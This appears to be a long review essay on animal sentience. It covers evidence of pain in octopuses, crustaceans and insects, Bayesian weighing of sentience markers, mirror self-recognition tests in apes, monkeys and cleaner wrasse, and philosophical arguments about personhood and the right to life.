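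Local anaesthetics also have a weakness as evidence, because they block nerves near the wound. If a drug stops the signal before it reaches the brain, the animal should stop tending the wound whether or not it would have felt anything. In *Impact of Lidocaine on Pain-Related Grooming in Cuttlefish*, Kuo, Sneddon and colleagues (2022) injected acid into one arm of young cuttlefish, which then stroked the spot with their other arms, for longer when the acid was stronger. Lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, greatly reduced the stroking. The experimenters concluded that the animals were aware of the damage, but the result would be the same if a cuttlefish's brain located the damage and directed an arm to it without any awareness.

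A drug that acts on the brain is a better test. Early experiments suggested that morphine made crabs and mantis shrimps react less to shocks. But Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*, found that crabs with acid in one leg rubbed that leg and held it off the floor just as much after a dose of morphine. Morphine made the crabs move less generally, which probably explains the earlier results. Crabs might control pain without opioids, so this result does not show that they feel none. But Elwood admits that researchers would have taken a reduction in these responses as evidence of pain. If so, the lack of a reduction should count at least slightly against it.

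### Learning to seek relief

Octopuses and cuttlefish learn very well, but other changes in their behaviour are easy to mistake for learning. If a cuttlefish sees a prawn inside a glass tube, it attacks a few times and then gives up. It may have learned that attacking doesn't work, or it may just have got used to the prawn. In a 1985 experiment, squid got food for attacking a horizontal rectangle and a 20-volt shock for attacking a vertical one. They came to attack the horizontal rectangle more often, but the experimenters never tried the opposite pairing, so the squid may have found the horizontal one easier to see.

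Robyn Crook (2021) combined learning with pain relief in Bock's pygmy octopuses. Each octopus first explored a box whose chambers had different wall patterns, and Crook noted which chamber it preferred. She then injected one arm with either acetic acid or harmless salt water and confined the octopus to its preferred chamber. Later, some octopuses from each treatment received lidocaine and spent 20 minutes in the chamber they had liked less. Each of the four resulting groups had seven or eight animals.

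Octopuses injected with acid avoided the chamber they had originally preferred, while those injected with only salt water did not change their preference. Octopuses given lidocaine after the acid came to prefer the chamber where they received the lidocaine. Lidocaine had no such effect on uninjured octopuses, so the injured ones were not simply attracted to the drug. The acid also caused prolonged activity in the nerves between the arms and the brain, and lidocaine stopped it. Octopuses groomed the injected spot with their beaks and sometimes stripped away the skin there, which they do not do to cuts or pinches.

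Researchers use the same kind of test on rats, where a lasting preference for the place of relief is good evidence that the rats were in pain. But Crook's experiment lacked an important comparison group of octopuses that received acid, then salt water instead of lidocaine, before spending time in the second chamber. These octopuses might also have come to prefer that chamber, because it was not where the acid had hurt them or because the effects of the acid were fading by then. The experiment shows convincingly that octopuses learn to avoid a place where they were injured, but it is less clear that they learned to value the relief.

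### The scores

Octopuses lost their "very strong" grade because of this missing group. In 2021 Birch and colleagues had high or very high confidence that octopuses met seven of the eight criteria, all except trade-offs, which counted as "very strong" evidence. In the reassessment, Schnell and colleagues lowered their confidence that octopuses value pain relief from high to medium, which left six criteria, one short of "very strong". They did so after a closer reading of an old experiment, and no new experiment had counted against octopuses.

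Cuttlefish, by contrast, rose from four criteria to six because of new evidence on drugs and wound-tending. Much of the evidence for both changes came from the cuttlefish experiment with acid and lidocaine, which had only five or six animals in each group. Squid rose from four criteria to five after three kinds of painkiller reduced bobtail squid's responses to harm. Squid do not tend their wounds, even when they can reach them. Instead, an injury seems to make a squid more sensitive all over its body and quicker to flee, which may help it survive among predators.

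*Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (2022) gives crabs, lobsters and crayfish the same totals as the 2021 review. In the same year Gibbons and colleagues applied the eight criteria to six orders of insects in *Can insects feel pain?*

| Animals | Assessment | Criteria met | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| True crabs | 2021 and 2022 | 5 | Strong |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 2021 and 2022 | 3 | Substantial |
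| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 2021 and 2022 | 3 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters; caridean shrimps | 2021 | 2 | Some |
| Penaeid shrimps, including many farmed prawns | 2021 | 1 | Unknown or unlikely |
| Adult cockroaches and termites; adult flies and mosquitoes | 2022 | 6 | Strong |
| Adult bees, wasps and ants; butterflies and moths; crickets and grasshoppers | 2022 | 3 or 4 | Substantial |
| Adult beetles | 2022 | Fewer than 3 | Less than substantial |
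| Octopuses | 2021, then 2026 | 7, then 6 | Very strong, then strong |
| Cuttlefish | 2021, then 2026 | 4, then 6 | Substantial, then strong |
| Squid | 2021, then 2026 | 4, then 5 | Substantial both times |
| Nautiluses | 2021, then 2026 | 1, then 1 | Unknown |

On the 2021 scale, meeting five criteria would make the evidence for squid "strong", but the reassessment still calls it "substantial". Octopuses and cuttlefish now have the same total, although the evidence for octopuses is better on several criteria and comes from many more experiments.

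Flies score above bees even though bees do much cleverer things in the laboratory. Fruit flies are among the most heavily studied animals in biology, so researchers have had far more chances to find each trait in them. The evidence on bees has also grown since 2022. In a 2024 experiment by Gibbons and colleagues, bumblebees groomed an antenna more after a probe heated to 65°C touched it than after an unheated probe did. This is the kind of wound-directed behaviour that the sixth criterion requires.

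### What six markers are worth

As an example with invented numbers shows, how strongly the criteria together support sentience depends on how closely they are connected, so meeting six is not necessarily twice as strong evidence as meeting three.

Suppose you initially think there is a 10% chance that an animal is sentient, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that each marker is twice as common among sentient animals as among animals that feel nothing. According to Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, each marker you find should then double the odds. Six markers multiply the odds by 2⁶, or 64, which makes them 64 to 9. The probability of sentience is then 64 ÷ (64 + 9), or about 88%.

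This calculation assumes that the markers are independent, meaning that among sentient animals, and among non-sentient ones, having one marker makes an animal no more likely to have another. If the six markers instead form two clusters, and an animal with one marker in a cluster almost always has the rest, they count as only two independent markers. The odds are then multiplied by 4, giving 4 to 9, or about 31%, even though the animal has met six criteria.

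The eight criteria overlap. For example, an animal must have nociceptors to have nerves connecting them to its brain. In a foreword to the 2021 review, the psychologist Nicola Clayton wondered whether responding to painkillers and seeking them out tend to go together. Crook's octopus experiment is evidence for several criteria, so a flaw in it could affect more than one score. Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, therefore give more weight to findings that rule out different explanations than to several measures of the same response.

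The starting probability matters as well. Someone who began at 1% would reach only 39% after six independent markers, while someone who began at 50% would reach 98%. Two people could therefore agree about every experiment on crabs and still disagree about whether crabs are probably sentient. The grades "strong" and "substantial" describe the amount of evidence, and converting them into a probability requires choosing a starting point.

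### Markers without feeling

Each marker doubles the odds in the example only because it is more common in animals that feel. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, Georgia Mason and Michelle Lavery argue that many supposed signs of sentience do not indicate it. They look at four kinds of subject that they take to lack feeling: spinal cords cut off from the brain, plants and single-celled organisms, mammals and birds without a forebrain, and humans who are unaware of what they are responding to. They call these "S.P.U.D." subjects, for spinal, plants and protozoa, decerebrate and unaware.

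Between them, these subjects approach some things and withdraw from others, show apparent emotion, and react differently when hungry or given painkillers. They can learn that one stimulus predicts another, sometimes across a gap in time. A rat whose spinal cord has lost contact with its brain can learn to keep a leg raised to avoid a shock. Mason and Lavery conclude that none of these responses is good evidence that a fish feels pain.

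Several of the eight criteria are much weaker evidence than they seem if their markers are just as common in subjects without feeling. Such markers should not change the odds that an animal is sentient, however many it shows. This objection applies most clearly to nociceptors, simple learning and the effects of local anaesthetics. It applies less to animals that seek relief only when injured, or to bees that choose a hot feeder by its colour.

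One reply is that no single S.P.U.D. subject does everything on the list. A severed spinal cord can learn to hold up a leg but does not weigh a shock against the quality of a shell, and a plant does neither. An animal that does everything on the list differs from all of these subjects, so the combination may be good evidence even if each part is weak. A second reply is that Mason and Lavery must also assume that mammals without a forebrain feel nothing. Merker and Panksepp, who thought that basic feelings arise in the midbrain, would reject that assumption. But this second reply does not apply to plants or spinal cords, which are enough to discredit the simplest markers.

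Mason and Lavery recommend other tests, including ones in which an animal reports its own state. Experimenters could train a rat, using rewards, to press one lever after receiving a drug that makes people anxious and another lever when it has had no drug. If the rat later presses the "anxious" lever in a frightening situation without the drug, it seems to be recognising how it feels. It could still be responding to a bodily change that it does not feel, such as a racing heart, but pressing the lever is closer to human testimony than rubbing a wound is. Mason and Lavery also want researchers to check whether people can pass such tests without being aware of any feeling.

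### Animals that nobody has studied

The scores depend on how much a group has been studied as well as on whether it is sentient. Nautiluses meet only one criterion, but very few people have studied them, and nobody has tested whether they tend wounds. In the 2021 review, Birch and colleagues were never confident that a group of crustaceans or cephalopods failed a criterion. Gibbons and colleagues found no good evidence that insects failed any criterion either.

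This might raise the suspicion that the method can only give a positive answer or none at all. Birch and colleagues reply that they chose these groups because the animals already seemed likely to be sentient, and that they might well have concluded with very high confidence that jellyfish fail the criteria. The reply is reasonable, but it means that the framework has had little testing on animals that seem unlikely to be sentient.

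Good evidence that an animal lacks a marker of sentience should lower our estimate of the probability that it is sentient, but a lack of experiments should leave the estimate unchanged. If a marker occurs in 80% of sentient animals and 40% of others, finding it doubles the odds of sentience. Showing that it is absent multiplies the odds by 20/60, since 20% of sentient animals and 60% of others lack it. That would reduce a 10% probability of sentience to about 4%. The number of criteria met is the same whether a marker is absent or untested, so anyone who uses the scores has to check which unmet criteria were tested.

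Birch and colleagues recommend reasoning from well-studied animals to their relatives. Hardly any of the about 15,000 decapod species have been tested in these experiments, but the same is true of mammals, and nobody doubts that a rare vole can feel pain just because most of the evidence comes from laboratory rats. This reasoning works well when the relatives have similar brains. It is less safe to reason from a shore crab to a penaeid shrimp, because Birch and colleagues were not confident that the shrimp's brain can combine information from several senses.

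The gap between the animals that scientists study and the animals that people use is especially wide for insects. *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects* (Sánchez-Velázquez and Hernández-Álvarez, 2026) reports that most experiments use a few species, mainly fruit flies, and that little evidence exists on commonly farmed ones such as black soldier flies, mealworms and crickets. Farmers also kill many insects as larvae, whose nervous systems may differ greatly from those of adults.

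### Feelings other than pain

All eight criteria are about harm and relief. Schnell and colleagues explain that their framework assesses pain because most existing experiments on invertebrates test for it. The criteria could therefore miss a sentient animal that felt little or no pain.

A good case for insect sentience would probably not rest on pain alone. In 1984 Eisemann and colleagues, who thought insect pain very unlikely, collected cases of insects that walked on crushed feet without limping or kept eating while a mantis ate them. Insects do not always ignore injuries, though, as the bees that groomed a heated antenna show. According to SelfAwarePatterns' blog summary, *The edge of sentience in animals* (2024), Birch concludes in his 2024 book that focusing on pain "does not serve insects well" and turns to evidence of moods, working memory and attention.

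Some of the evidence concerns moods. In a 2016 experiment by Clint Perry, Luigi Baciadonna and Lars Chittka, bumblebees learned that one colour meant sugar and another did not. Bees that then received an unexpected drop of sugar solution flew sooner to a colour halfway between the two, as if they were more hopeful of finding sugar there. A drug that blocks dopamine removed the effect. Bava and colleagues count this as evidence that bees have emotional states. However, Berridge linked dopamine to wanting a reward rather than enjoying it, so the sugar may have made the bees keener to look for more without making them feel any better.

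Moods may also spread between bees. Romero-González and colleagues (2025), in *Positive affective contagion in bumble bees*, trained bees on two colours in much the same way. Some then spent time with another bee that had just received a surprise reward. These bees were quicker and more likely to land on flowers of an in-between colour, although they had received no extra sugar themselves. Seeing the other bee was enough to produce the effect, without any physical contact.

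This may be a simple version of the way people catch cheerfulness from each other. But foraging bumblebees also use one another as clues to where food is. A bee that sees an excited nestmate may just expect more food, and so be more willing to try a doubtful flower. It would help to know whether these bees also become bolder in situations unrelated to food, because a real mood should affect many kinds of behaviour, whereas news about food should mainly affect foraging.

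Play is harder to explain as a response to information about food. The zoologist Gordon Burghardt's criteria, which *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses, Octopus bimaculoides* sets out, require that play have no immediate function and that animals do it voluntarily or for its own sake. In *Do bumble bees play?* (2022), Samadi Galpayage Dona and colleagues let 45 bumblebees walk from their nest to a feeding area along a clear path with small wooden balls on either side. The bees could reach their food without going near the balls, but many left the path to roll them, and one bee did so 117 times. Younger bees rolled balls more than older ones, as one would expect of play.

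In a second experiment, other bees spent time in two chambers of different colours, only one of which held balls that could roll. When the experimenters took the balls away and let the bees choose, they preferred the colour that had gone with the rolling balls. So the bees were seeking out the place where they had been able to roll balls, not just bumping into balls in their way, much as Crook's octopuses sought out the place where they had received lidocaine. Bees may have evolved an urge to roll balls because it trains muscles they need for handling flowers. That would not count against enjoyment, since children's play is also useful. It remains unclear whether the bees like rolling balls or only want to.

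The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey thinks that seeking out sensations for their own sake is among the better signs of sentience. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, he also asks whether animals have a strong sense of self centred on what they feel, and whether they use their own minds to understand what others are feeling. A ball-rolling bumblebee might pass the first of these tests, but Humphrey thinks sentience is probably confined to mammals and birds, because he ties it to having a self that the sensations matter to.

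## Self-awareness and the tests for it

Humphrey's idea of the self centres on feelings, but most experiments on self-awareness in animals test for something else, such as whether an animal recognises its own body in a mirror. "Self-awareness" covers several abilities, and an animal could have one without the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the simplest is probably very common among animals, while the most elaborate, in which people see themselves as characters in a life story, may occur only in humans.

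### Five kinds of self-awareness

An animal that moves has to tell changes in what it senses that it causes itself from those caused by changes in the world. When it turns its head, everything it sees shifts sideways, and it must not react as if the world had moved. Experimenters can test this ability by showing an animal live video of itself and video that runs a second late. Capuchin monkeys clearly tell the two apart, according to *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?*, though they give no sign of recognising themselves.

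Body awareness includes knowing how big one's body is and when it is in the way. Dogs, crows, snakes and bumblebees can choose openings that fit them. In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, the primatologist Frans de Waal (2019) cites a harder test that elephants passed. An elephant had to hand over a stick tied to the mat it was standing on, which required stepping off the mat first.

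An animal may also be aware of how it ranks against others. Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues (2024), in *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size*, tested this in cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off other fish and rank themselves by size. They showed 15 fish photographs of strangers that were 10% larger than themselves, the same size or 10% smaller, and the fish threatened them all. Eight of the fish then spent a week with a mirror, and afterwards they threatened the larger and equal strangers much less than the smaller ones. The seven fish without a mirror stayed as aggressive as before. The fish that had a mirror seem to have learned from it how their size compared with a rival's.

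Awareness of one's own mental states is harder to test. One method is to see whether a monkey declines a memory test when it has forgotten the answer.

An animal may also be aware of itself as existing over time. In a 2007 experiment by Nicola Clayton and her colleagues, western scrub-jays learned that they would get no breakfast in one of two rooms. When they were later given nuts in the evening, they stored more of them in that room. This looks like planning, but a jay might do it without thinking of itself as the bird that would be hungry in the morning.

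### Gallup's mirror test

The psychologist Gordon Gallup published the best-known test of self-awareness in 1970. In *Self-Recognition in Primates*, he describes keeping young chimpanzees one at a time in a small cage with a full-length mirror for 10 days. At first they bobbed, called and made threats, as they would toward a stranger. After two or three days they began using the mirror to groom parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see, to pick food from between their teeth and to make faces.

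Gallup doubted that this description would convince other scientists, so he added a stricter test. He anaesthetised each chimpanzee, removed the mirror, and painted red dye on the top of one eyebrow ridge and the upper half of the opposite ear. He had tried the dye on his own skin to make sure he could not smell or feel it. After the chimpanzees recovered, he counted how often they touched the marked places with no mirror present. When he brought the mirror back, touches rose more than 25-fold. Some chimpanzees also looked at and sniffed the fingers that had touched the marks.

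Gallup counted how often the chimpanzees touched the marks without a mirror, and the count showed that they did not notice the dye until they saw it. He also marked chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. When shown one, they ignored the dye and treated the reflection as another animal, so seeing a red spot on a chimpanzee's face is not enough to make a chimpanzee touch its own.

Cecilia Heyes suggested in 1994 that the chimpanzees had been drowsy during the first count. As the anaesthetic wore off, they would have touched their faces more often and sometimes hit the marks by accident. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito reply in *The Mirror Test* that most researchers wait for a full recovery, sometimes for more than a day. In a 1997 experiment, chimpanzees also touched the marked eyebrow and ear far more than the unmarked ones. They did so as soon as the mirror appeared and then lost interest.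 If Heyes were right, the touching would have increased gradually. Her objection to Gallup's first experiment is reasonable, but it does not explain the later results.

### Apes that pass and monkeys that learn to

Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, give these pass rates for the species in which researchers have reported success:

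| Animal | Number tested | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 97 | About 40% |
| Orangutans | 6 | About 50% |
| Gorillas | 15 | About 30% |
| Bottlenose dolphins | 4 | All |
| Asian elephants | 3 | 1 |
| Magpies | 5 | 2 |
| Cleaner wrasse | 18 | 17 |

Most chimpanzees in the table failed, partly because of age. Anderson and Gallup's *Mirror self-recognition* describes a study of 92 captive chimpanzees in which only one of the 46 aged between two and six recognised itself. The ability was most common between the ages of eight and 15. Upbringing matters too, since chimpanzees raised alone in a laboratory never recognised themselves.

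Gorillas have been a puzzle, since they are more closely related to chimpanzees than orangutans are. In several experiments they showed great interest in a mark on their wrist, which they could see directly, but ignored the one on their brow. However, Koko, a gorilla raised by people and taught sign language, touched a mark on her head almost 50 times in front of a mirror.

Monkeys fail the mirror test without training. Gallup gave macaques up to 21 days with a mirror, and later gave one macaque more than 2,400 hours, but none used it to inspect itself. Monkeys that see food or a person in a mirror can still learn to turn round and look for the real thing. In a 1985 experiment, chimpanzees easily found hidden food by watching their own hand in a mirror, but rhesus monkeys failed and threatened the hand as if it belonged to another monkey.

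In 2015 Liangtang Chang and colleagues trained rhesus monkeys for up to 38 days by holding them in front of a mirror, shining an irritating laser on their faces, and giving them food for touching the spot. After thousands of trials, the monkeys touched marks on their faces that they saw in the mirror. Anderson and Gallup compare this training to giving someone the answers to an intelligence test. They point out that the monkeys also touched laser spots on the cage wall, as if their bodies were another surface where touching a spot might earn a reward.

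That criticism does not fit every case. *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* describes monkeys that failed the mark test but used a mirror to groom their head implants and look at their genitals. In *Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque*, experimenters touched a Japanese macaque and moved her limbs while she watched in a mirror. After two weeks she touched laser spots that she could see only in the mirror, though she had never been rewarded for touching herself. This is only one monkey, but the result suggests that monkeys can learn to connect the reflection with their own bodies if they see and feel the same thing at once.

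### Dolphins, elephants and magpies

A dolphin cannot touch a mark, so experimenters have to judge whether it is turning its body to see the mark in the mirror. In a 2001 study, Diana Reiss and Lori Marino marked many parts of the dolphins' bodies, and the dolphins did some things at the mirror that they never did away from it. This is good evidence, but it depends more on the observer's judgement than a count of touches does.

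Only one of the three elephants touched the mark on its head, and it failed when tested again. Two of the five magpies tried to remove coloured marks from their throats in 2008. Experiments on related birds later suggested that the magpies might have felt the marks on their feathers. When Manuel Soler and colleagues repeated the magpie experiment in 2020, they found no evidence that the birds recognised themselves. The evidence for self-recognition in magpies is now weak, and showing it in elephants would require more than one animal to pass.

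### A fish that scrapes its throat

Masanori Kohda and colleagues at Osaka reported in 2019 that cleaner wrasse pass the mirror test. The fish first attacked their reflections and later did odd things in front of them, such as swimming upside down. The experimenters then injected a brown mark under the skin of the throat. Three of the four fish scraped their throats on the bottom of the tank after seeing the mark in the mirror. They did not scrape without a mirror or when the injected material was colourless.

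Gallup told National Geographic that cleaner wrasse may take their reflection for another fish with a parasite, and scrape their own throats to alert that fish (Buehler, 2019, *This tiny fish can recognize itself in a mirror. Is it self-aware?*). He also thinks they have an "evolutionary, hardwired preoccupation" with spots that look like parasites, according to Hakai Magazine's *Is This Fish Self-Aware?*. But cleaner wrasse normally bite parasites on other fish. *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* argues that this instinct would therefore lead them to bite the mirror, which would count as failing the test.

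De Waal was also unconvinced. Many fish scrape themselves, so the behaviour is much weaker evidence of self-recognition than a chimpanzee's exploration of its own face. The injection might also irritate the skin. Rhesus monkeys with head implants use mirrors because they can both see and feel the implants, and de Waal concluded that the fish were closer to monkeys than to apes.

The 2022 experiments by Kohda and colleagues addressed these objections. All 14 new fish scraped a brown mark, but only when there was a mirror. Fish did not scrape green or blue marks injected in the same way. They scraped deeper injections just as often without a mirror, so the ordinary mark, which they scraped only with one, probably doesn't itch. Six marked fish that could see another marked fish through glass did not scrape at all, which is strong evidence against Gallup's idea that scraping is a signal to another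 fish.

A faint irritation might still contribute to the scraping if the fish also sees something like a parasite. The best evidence against this comes from experiments with photographs, reviewed in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary, 2025). After time with a mirror, cleaner wrasse attacked photographs of strangers but not of themselves, and they did not attack a picture of their own face on a stranger's body. They might have done this because they had learned to treat the face in the mirror as a harmless neighbour's. But when unmarked fish saw their own photograph with a brown spot painted on the throat, they scraped their throats, which they did not do when they saw a stranger's photograph. These fish had no mark that could irritate them, and the photograph did not move with them as a reflection would.

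In the newest experiment, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues marked nine cleaner fish that had never seen a mirror (*Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, 2025). Six scraped their throats within two hours of first seeing one. Each did so only after it had stopped attacking its reflection and swimming back and forth as if to test how the reflection moved. The experimenters conclude that the fish had a sense of self before they saw the mirror. On later days, three fish picked up pieces of shrimp, dropped them beside the mirror and followed the reflections down. This is remarkable if they were exploring how the mirror worked, though three fish is a very small sample.

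The same group had found something similar in 2022, when five of nine fish new to mirrors scraped their throats in an experiment meant as a control. Gallup and Anderson had argued that an animal new to mirrors should ignore the mark, as Gallup's chimpanzees did, and the group acknowledged that sceptics would count the result against the fish. The similar result in 2025 should therefore not count so heavily in favour of self-recognition. The order of events in the 2025 experiment does help the case, because it suggests that the fish worked something out before they scraped.

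Gallup and Anderson (2020), in *Self-Recognition in Animals*, find convincing evidence of self-recognition only in humans and some great apes. They ask for repeated results, ideally from different laboratories, a reasonable number of animals that pass, and experiments that rule out other explanations. Researchers have now tested more cleaner wrasse than any other animal except chimpanzees, and their experiments rule out other explanations reasonably well. But most of the evidence comes from one laboratory, and the same results from another would make it much stronger.

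### What a pass means

Gallup thinks an animal must already have a concept of itself to recognise itself in a mirror. He has also argued that an animal with such a concept can use its own experience to work out what others know or want. For example, most people who see someone carrying a large box towards a door will hold the door open, because they know what it is like to have their hands full.

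On a more modest reading, the animal only matches what it sees to what it feels. When a chimpanzee raises its arm, the arm in the mirror goes up at the same moment, and the animal learns that the body in the mirror is its own. It can then find a mark on its forehead without thinking about its own mind. This is enough to explain the chimpanzees' success in the 1970 test.

Matching movements is not enough to explain the fish's response to photographs, which don't move. Kohda and colleagues conclude that cleaner wrasse have a mental image of themselves, and therefore what psychologists call private self-awareness, which is awareness of one's own inner states. The mental image is plausible, but private self-awareness does not follow from it. A fish that remembers what its face looks like has a mental image of its face, but it may not be aware of having that image, just as it can remember where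 a rock is without thinking about its memory.

### What a failure means

An animal may fail the mark test because it does not recognise itself, or because it doesn't care about marks. If the first fish experiment had used only green and blue marks, its results would have suggested that cleaner wrasse cannot recognise themselves. Kohda and colleagues therefore think many of the failures in other species are false negatives. But indifference to marks does not explain why monkeys and gorillas that touch marks on their wrists ignore the ones on their faces. When experimenters put chocolate cream on marmosets' heads, some tried to lick it off the mirror.

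Gorillas and rhesus monkeys tend to avoid direct gaze, which might keep them from studying the face in the mirror. Experimenters tested two gorillas with angled mirrors that prevented them from meeting their own eyes, but the gorillas still failed the test.

Vision may also be the wrong sense for testing some animals. Dogs take little interest in mirrors, but they spend longer sniffing their own odour when someone has altered it. *Smelling themselves* reports that they also spend longer on the altered odour than on the added smell alone, so the novelty of that smell does not fully explain their interest. This might be equivalent to noticing a mark on their face in a mirror, or the dogs may just notice that a familiar smell has changed.

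A pass-or-fail test encourages the idea that a few species are self-aware and the rest are not. De Waal calls this a "Big Bang" theory and thinks self-awareness builds up in layers. He argues that every animal needs some sense of self. A monkey, for example, must know whether a branch will bear its weight. Capuchins fail the mark test but do not treat their reflection as a stranger. Females made about 38 times as much eye contact with their reflection as with an unfamiliar monkey.

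De Waal is right that failing the mark test does not show that an animal lacks all self-awareness. But his layers still suggest a single scale with humans and other apes at the top, and the five kinds of self-awareness may not increase together. A cleaner wrasse might recognise its face but be unable to plan, and the reverse might be true of a scrub-jay. It seems better to describe what each animal can do than to assign it a level.

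### Monkeys that decline a memory test

The experiment that comes closest to testing awareness of one's own mind uses a memory test rather than a mirror. In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton reported on two rhesus monkeys that looked at a picture on a screen and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. A correct answer earned a peanut and a mistake earned nothing. On most trials, before the other pictures appeared, the monkey could decline the test and receive an ordinary food pellet, which it liked less than a peanut. On the remaining trials it had to take the test.

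The monkeys did better on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they had to take, as we would expect if they knew when they had forgotten and declined those tests. They decided before they saw the choice, so they could not have been judging how hard it looked. On some trials Hampton showed no picture at the start, so there was nothing to remember, and the monkeys declined more often.

Carruthers, who doubts that there is any fact about whether monkeys are conscious, thinks that such results do not require monkeys to know anything about their own minds. A monkey that remembers the picture well will strongly expect a peanut from taking the test. If the memory is weak or missing, the test will seem less attractive, perhaps because it makes the monkey uneasy, and the monkey will take the pellet. The strength of the memory affects the choice without the monkey thinking "I have forgotten."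 Similarly, thirst makes a dog go to its bowl without the dog having to think about being thirsty.

This explanation is simpler and fits Hampton's results. It is hard to see what choice by a monkey could rule it out, because any thought about a memory would also depend on that memory. But the results show that monkeys can use the state of their own memory to make decisions, which is more than remembering a picture. If Carruthers is right about the unease, that unease might also be a bad feeling in an animal that doesn't know it is having one.

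### Self-awareness and moral concern

An animal that fails all of these tests may still suffer. Human babies do not recognise themselves in a mirror until they are about 18 months old, but they can feel pain well before then. Chimpanzees that researchers raised alone also failed the mirror test, even though being raised alone severely harms chimpanzees.

Passing a self-awareness test doesn't show that an animal can suffer either. Anderson and Gallup point out that programmers can make a robot imitate some of the behaviour of self-recognition, but hardly anyone thinks such a robot can suffer. Almost any animal that moves must register its own movements, so this ability does little to distinguish animals that feel from those that don't. Body awareness may distinguish them slightly better, because an animal that knows where its wound is can guard it, but a bumblebee might judge the width of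 a gap without feeling anything.

If an animal can suffer, some kinds of self-awareness affect what can make it suffer. An animal aware of its standing with others might be distressed by losing rank, as well as by the bites that go with it. An animal that thinks about its own future might dread an operation days before. It might also cope better with the pain if it knew the pain would soon end, as a person at the dentist does and a dog at the vet probably does not. Some arguments about killing also depend on whether an animal has a sense of its future, but it can be in pain without one.

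Awareness of one's own mental states could matter more. Higher-order theories make consciousness depend on it, so if they are right, an animal without it would feel nothing. Even then, failing Hampton's test would be weak evidence that an animal cannot suffer. To pass, the animal has to use knowledge of its own memory to choose between rewards, and under these theories, feeling pain does not require that ability. Anyone who thinks it does has to explain why newborn babies can suffer, since they could not choose between a test and a pellet either.

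## Personhood and the claims it is said to give

A sense of one's own future matters most in arguments about killing. Many philosophers think that killing a person is far worse than killing a fish because of something persons can do, such as plan for next year. They define "person" differently, and few use it to mean "human being".

### What "person" means

John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, defined a person as a thinking being with reason and reflection that "can consider itself as itself, the same thinking thing, in different times and places". Being a man required only a living human body. Locke thought that a creature of human shape with no more reason than a cat would still be a man, and that a parrot that could discuss philosophy would still be a parrot. By his definition, though, only the parrot would be a person. He wanted the distinction mainly to decide whom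 we can justly punish, because he thought people are responsible only for actions they can be conscious of as their own.

Kant used "person" for rational beings, who can act on principles they give themselves. He held that persons are ends in themselves, while beings without reason are things, which people may use merely as means. An ape that remembered yesterday and looked forward to tomorrow might be a person for Locke, but for Kant it would also have to be able to ask itself whether it ought to do what it wanted.

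In *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972), the philosopher Michael Tooley used "person" to mean a being with a serious moral right to life. Studying minds is not enough to establish who is a person in this sense, because a moral argument is also needed to show which kinds of mind give a being that right.

A legal person is anyone or anything to which the law gives rights or duties of its own. Companies are legal persons although they have no minds. American law once treated enslaved people as property, although they were human beings and persons in both Locke's sense and Kant's.

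| Category | Newborn baby | Adult chimpanzee | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person for Locke | No | Possibly | No |
| Person for Kant | Disputed | Probably not | No |
| Person for Tooley | No, if his argument works | Possibly | No |
| Human being | Yes | No | No |
| Legal person | Yes | Not in any American court so far | Yes |

### Tooley's argument about the right to life

Tooley argued that only a being with a concept of itself as continuing over time can have a right to life. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

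1. If you have a right to something, then others have a duty not to deprive you of it if you want it.
2. So you can have a right only to something you are capable of wanting.
3. The right to life is a right to go on existing as a subject of experiences.
4. You can want something only if you have a concept of it.
5. So you can have a right to life only if you have a concept of yourself as a continuing subject of experiences.

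Tooley defended the claim about what the right to life protects by imagining someone reprogramming an adult's brain to change all its memories, beliefs and personality traits. The body would survive, but most people would think that whoever did this had destroyed somebody.

The argument gives different results for different rights. A kitten can want a pain to stop without having any idea of itself existing next week, so it can have a right not to be tortured but not a right to life. Tooley thought this matched what most people already believe about kittens.

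Singer drew a similar line in *Practical Ethics* (1979), where he used "person" for a rational and self-conscious being. He was then a preference utilitarian and judged acts by how far they satisfied or thwarted desires. Pain is bad for a woman and a fish alike, but killing a woman who hopes to see her children grow up also thwarts that hope and nearly everything else she wants. Killing does not thwart such desires in a fish that cannot think of itself as having a future.

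Singer also considered whether beings without self-awareness are replaceable. If a farmer painlessly killed a fish and bred another that lived just as happily, total happiness might be no lower. A utilitarian could therefore accept some painless killing and still condemn boiling a lobster alive. Singer later adopted a form of utilitarianism that counts only pleasure and suffering, so he could no longer treat thwarted desires as a separate reason against killing. The loss of future happiness would still count, as would the fear that killings cause among people who hear of them.

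### Babies, sleepers and animals that plan

Newborn babies almost certainly have no concept of themselves as continuing subjects. Tooley accepted that they therefore have no right to life, and suggested treating killing them as permissible for about the first week after birth. Most people think this shows that one of his premises is false.

The best premise to reject is that a being can have a right only to what it can want. A vaccine is good for a baby that cannot want it, and it seems natural to say that the baby has a right to it. If rights protect what is good for a being, whether or not the being can want it, a baby can have a right to life, but so can a hen with a good life ahead of it. Rejecting the premise therefore makes it harder to explain why killing animals for food is permissible.

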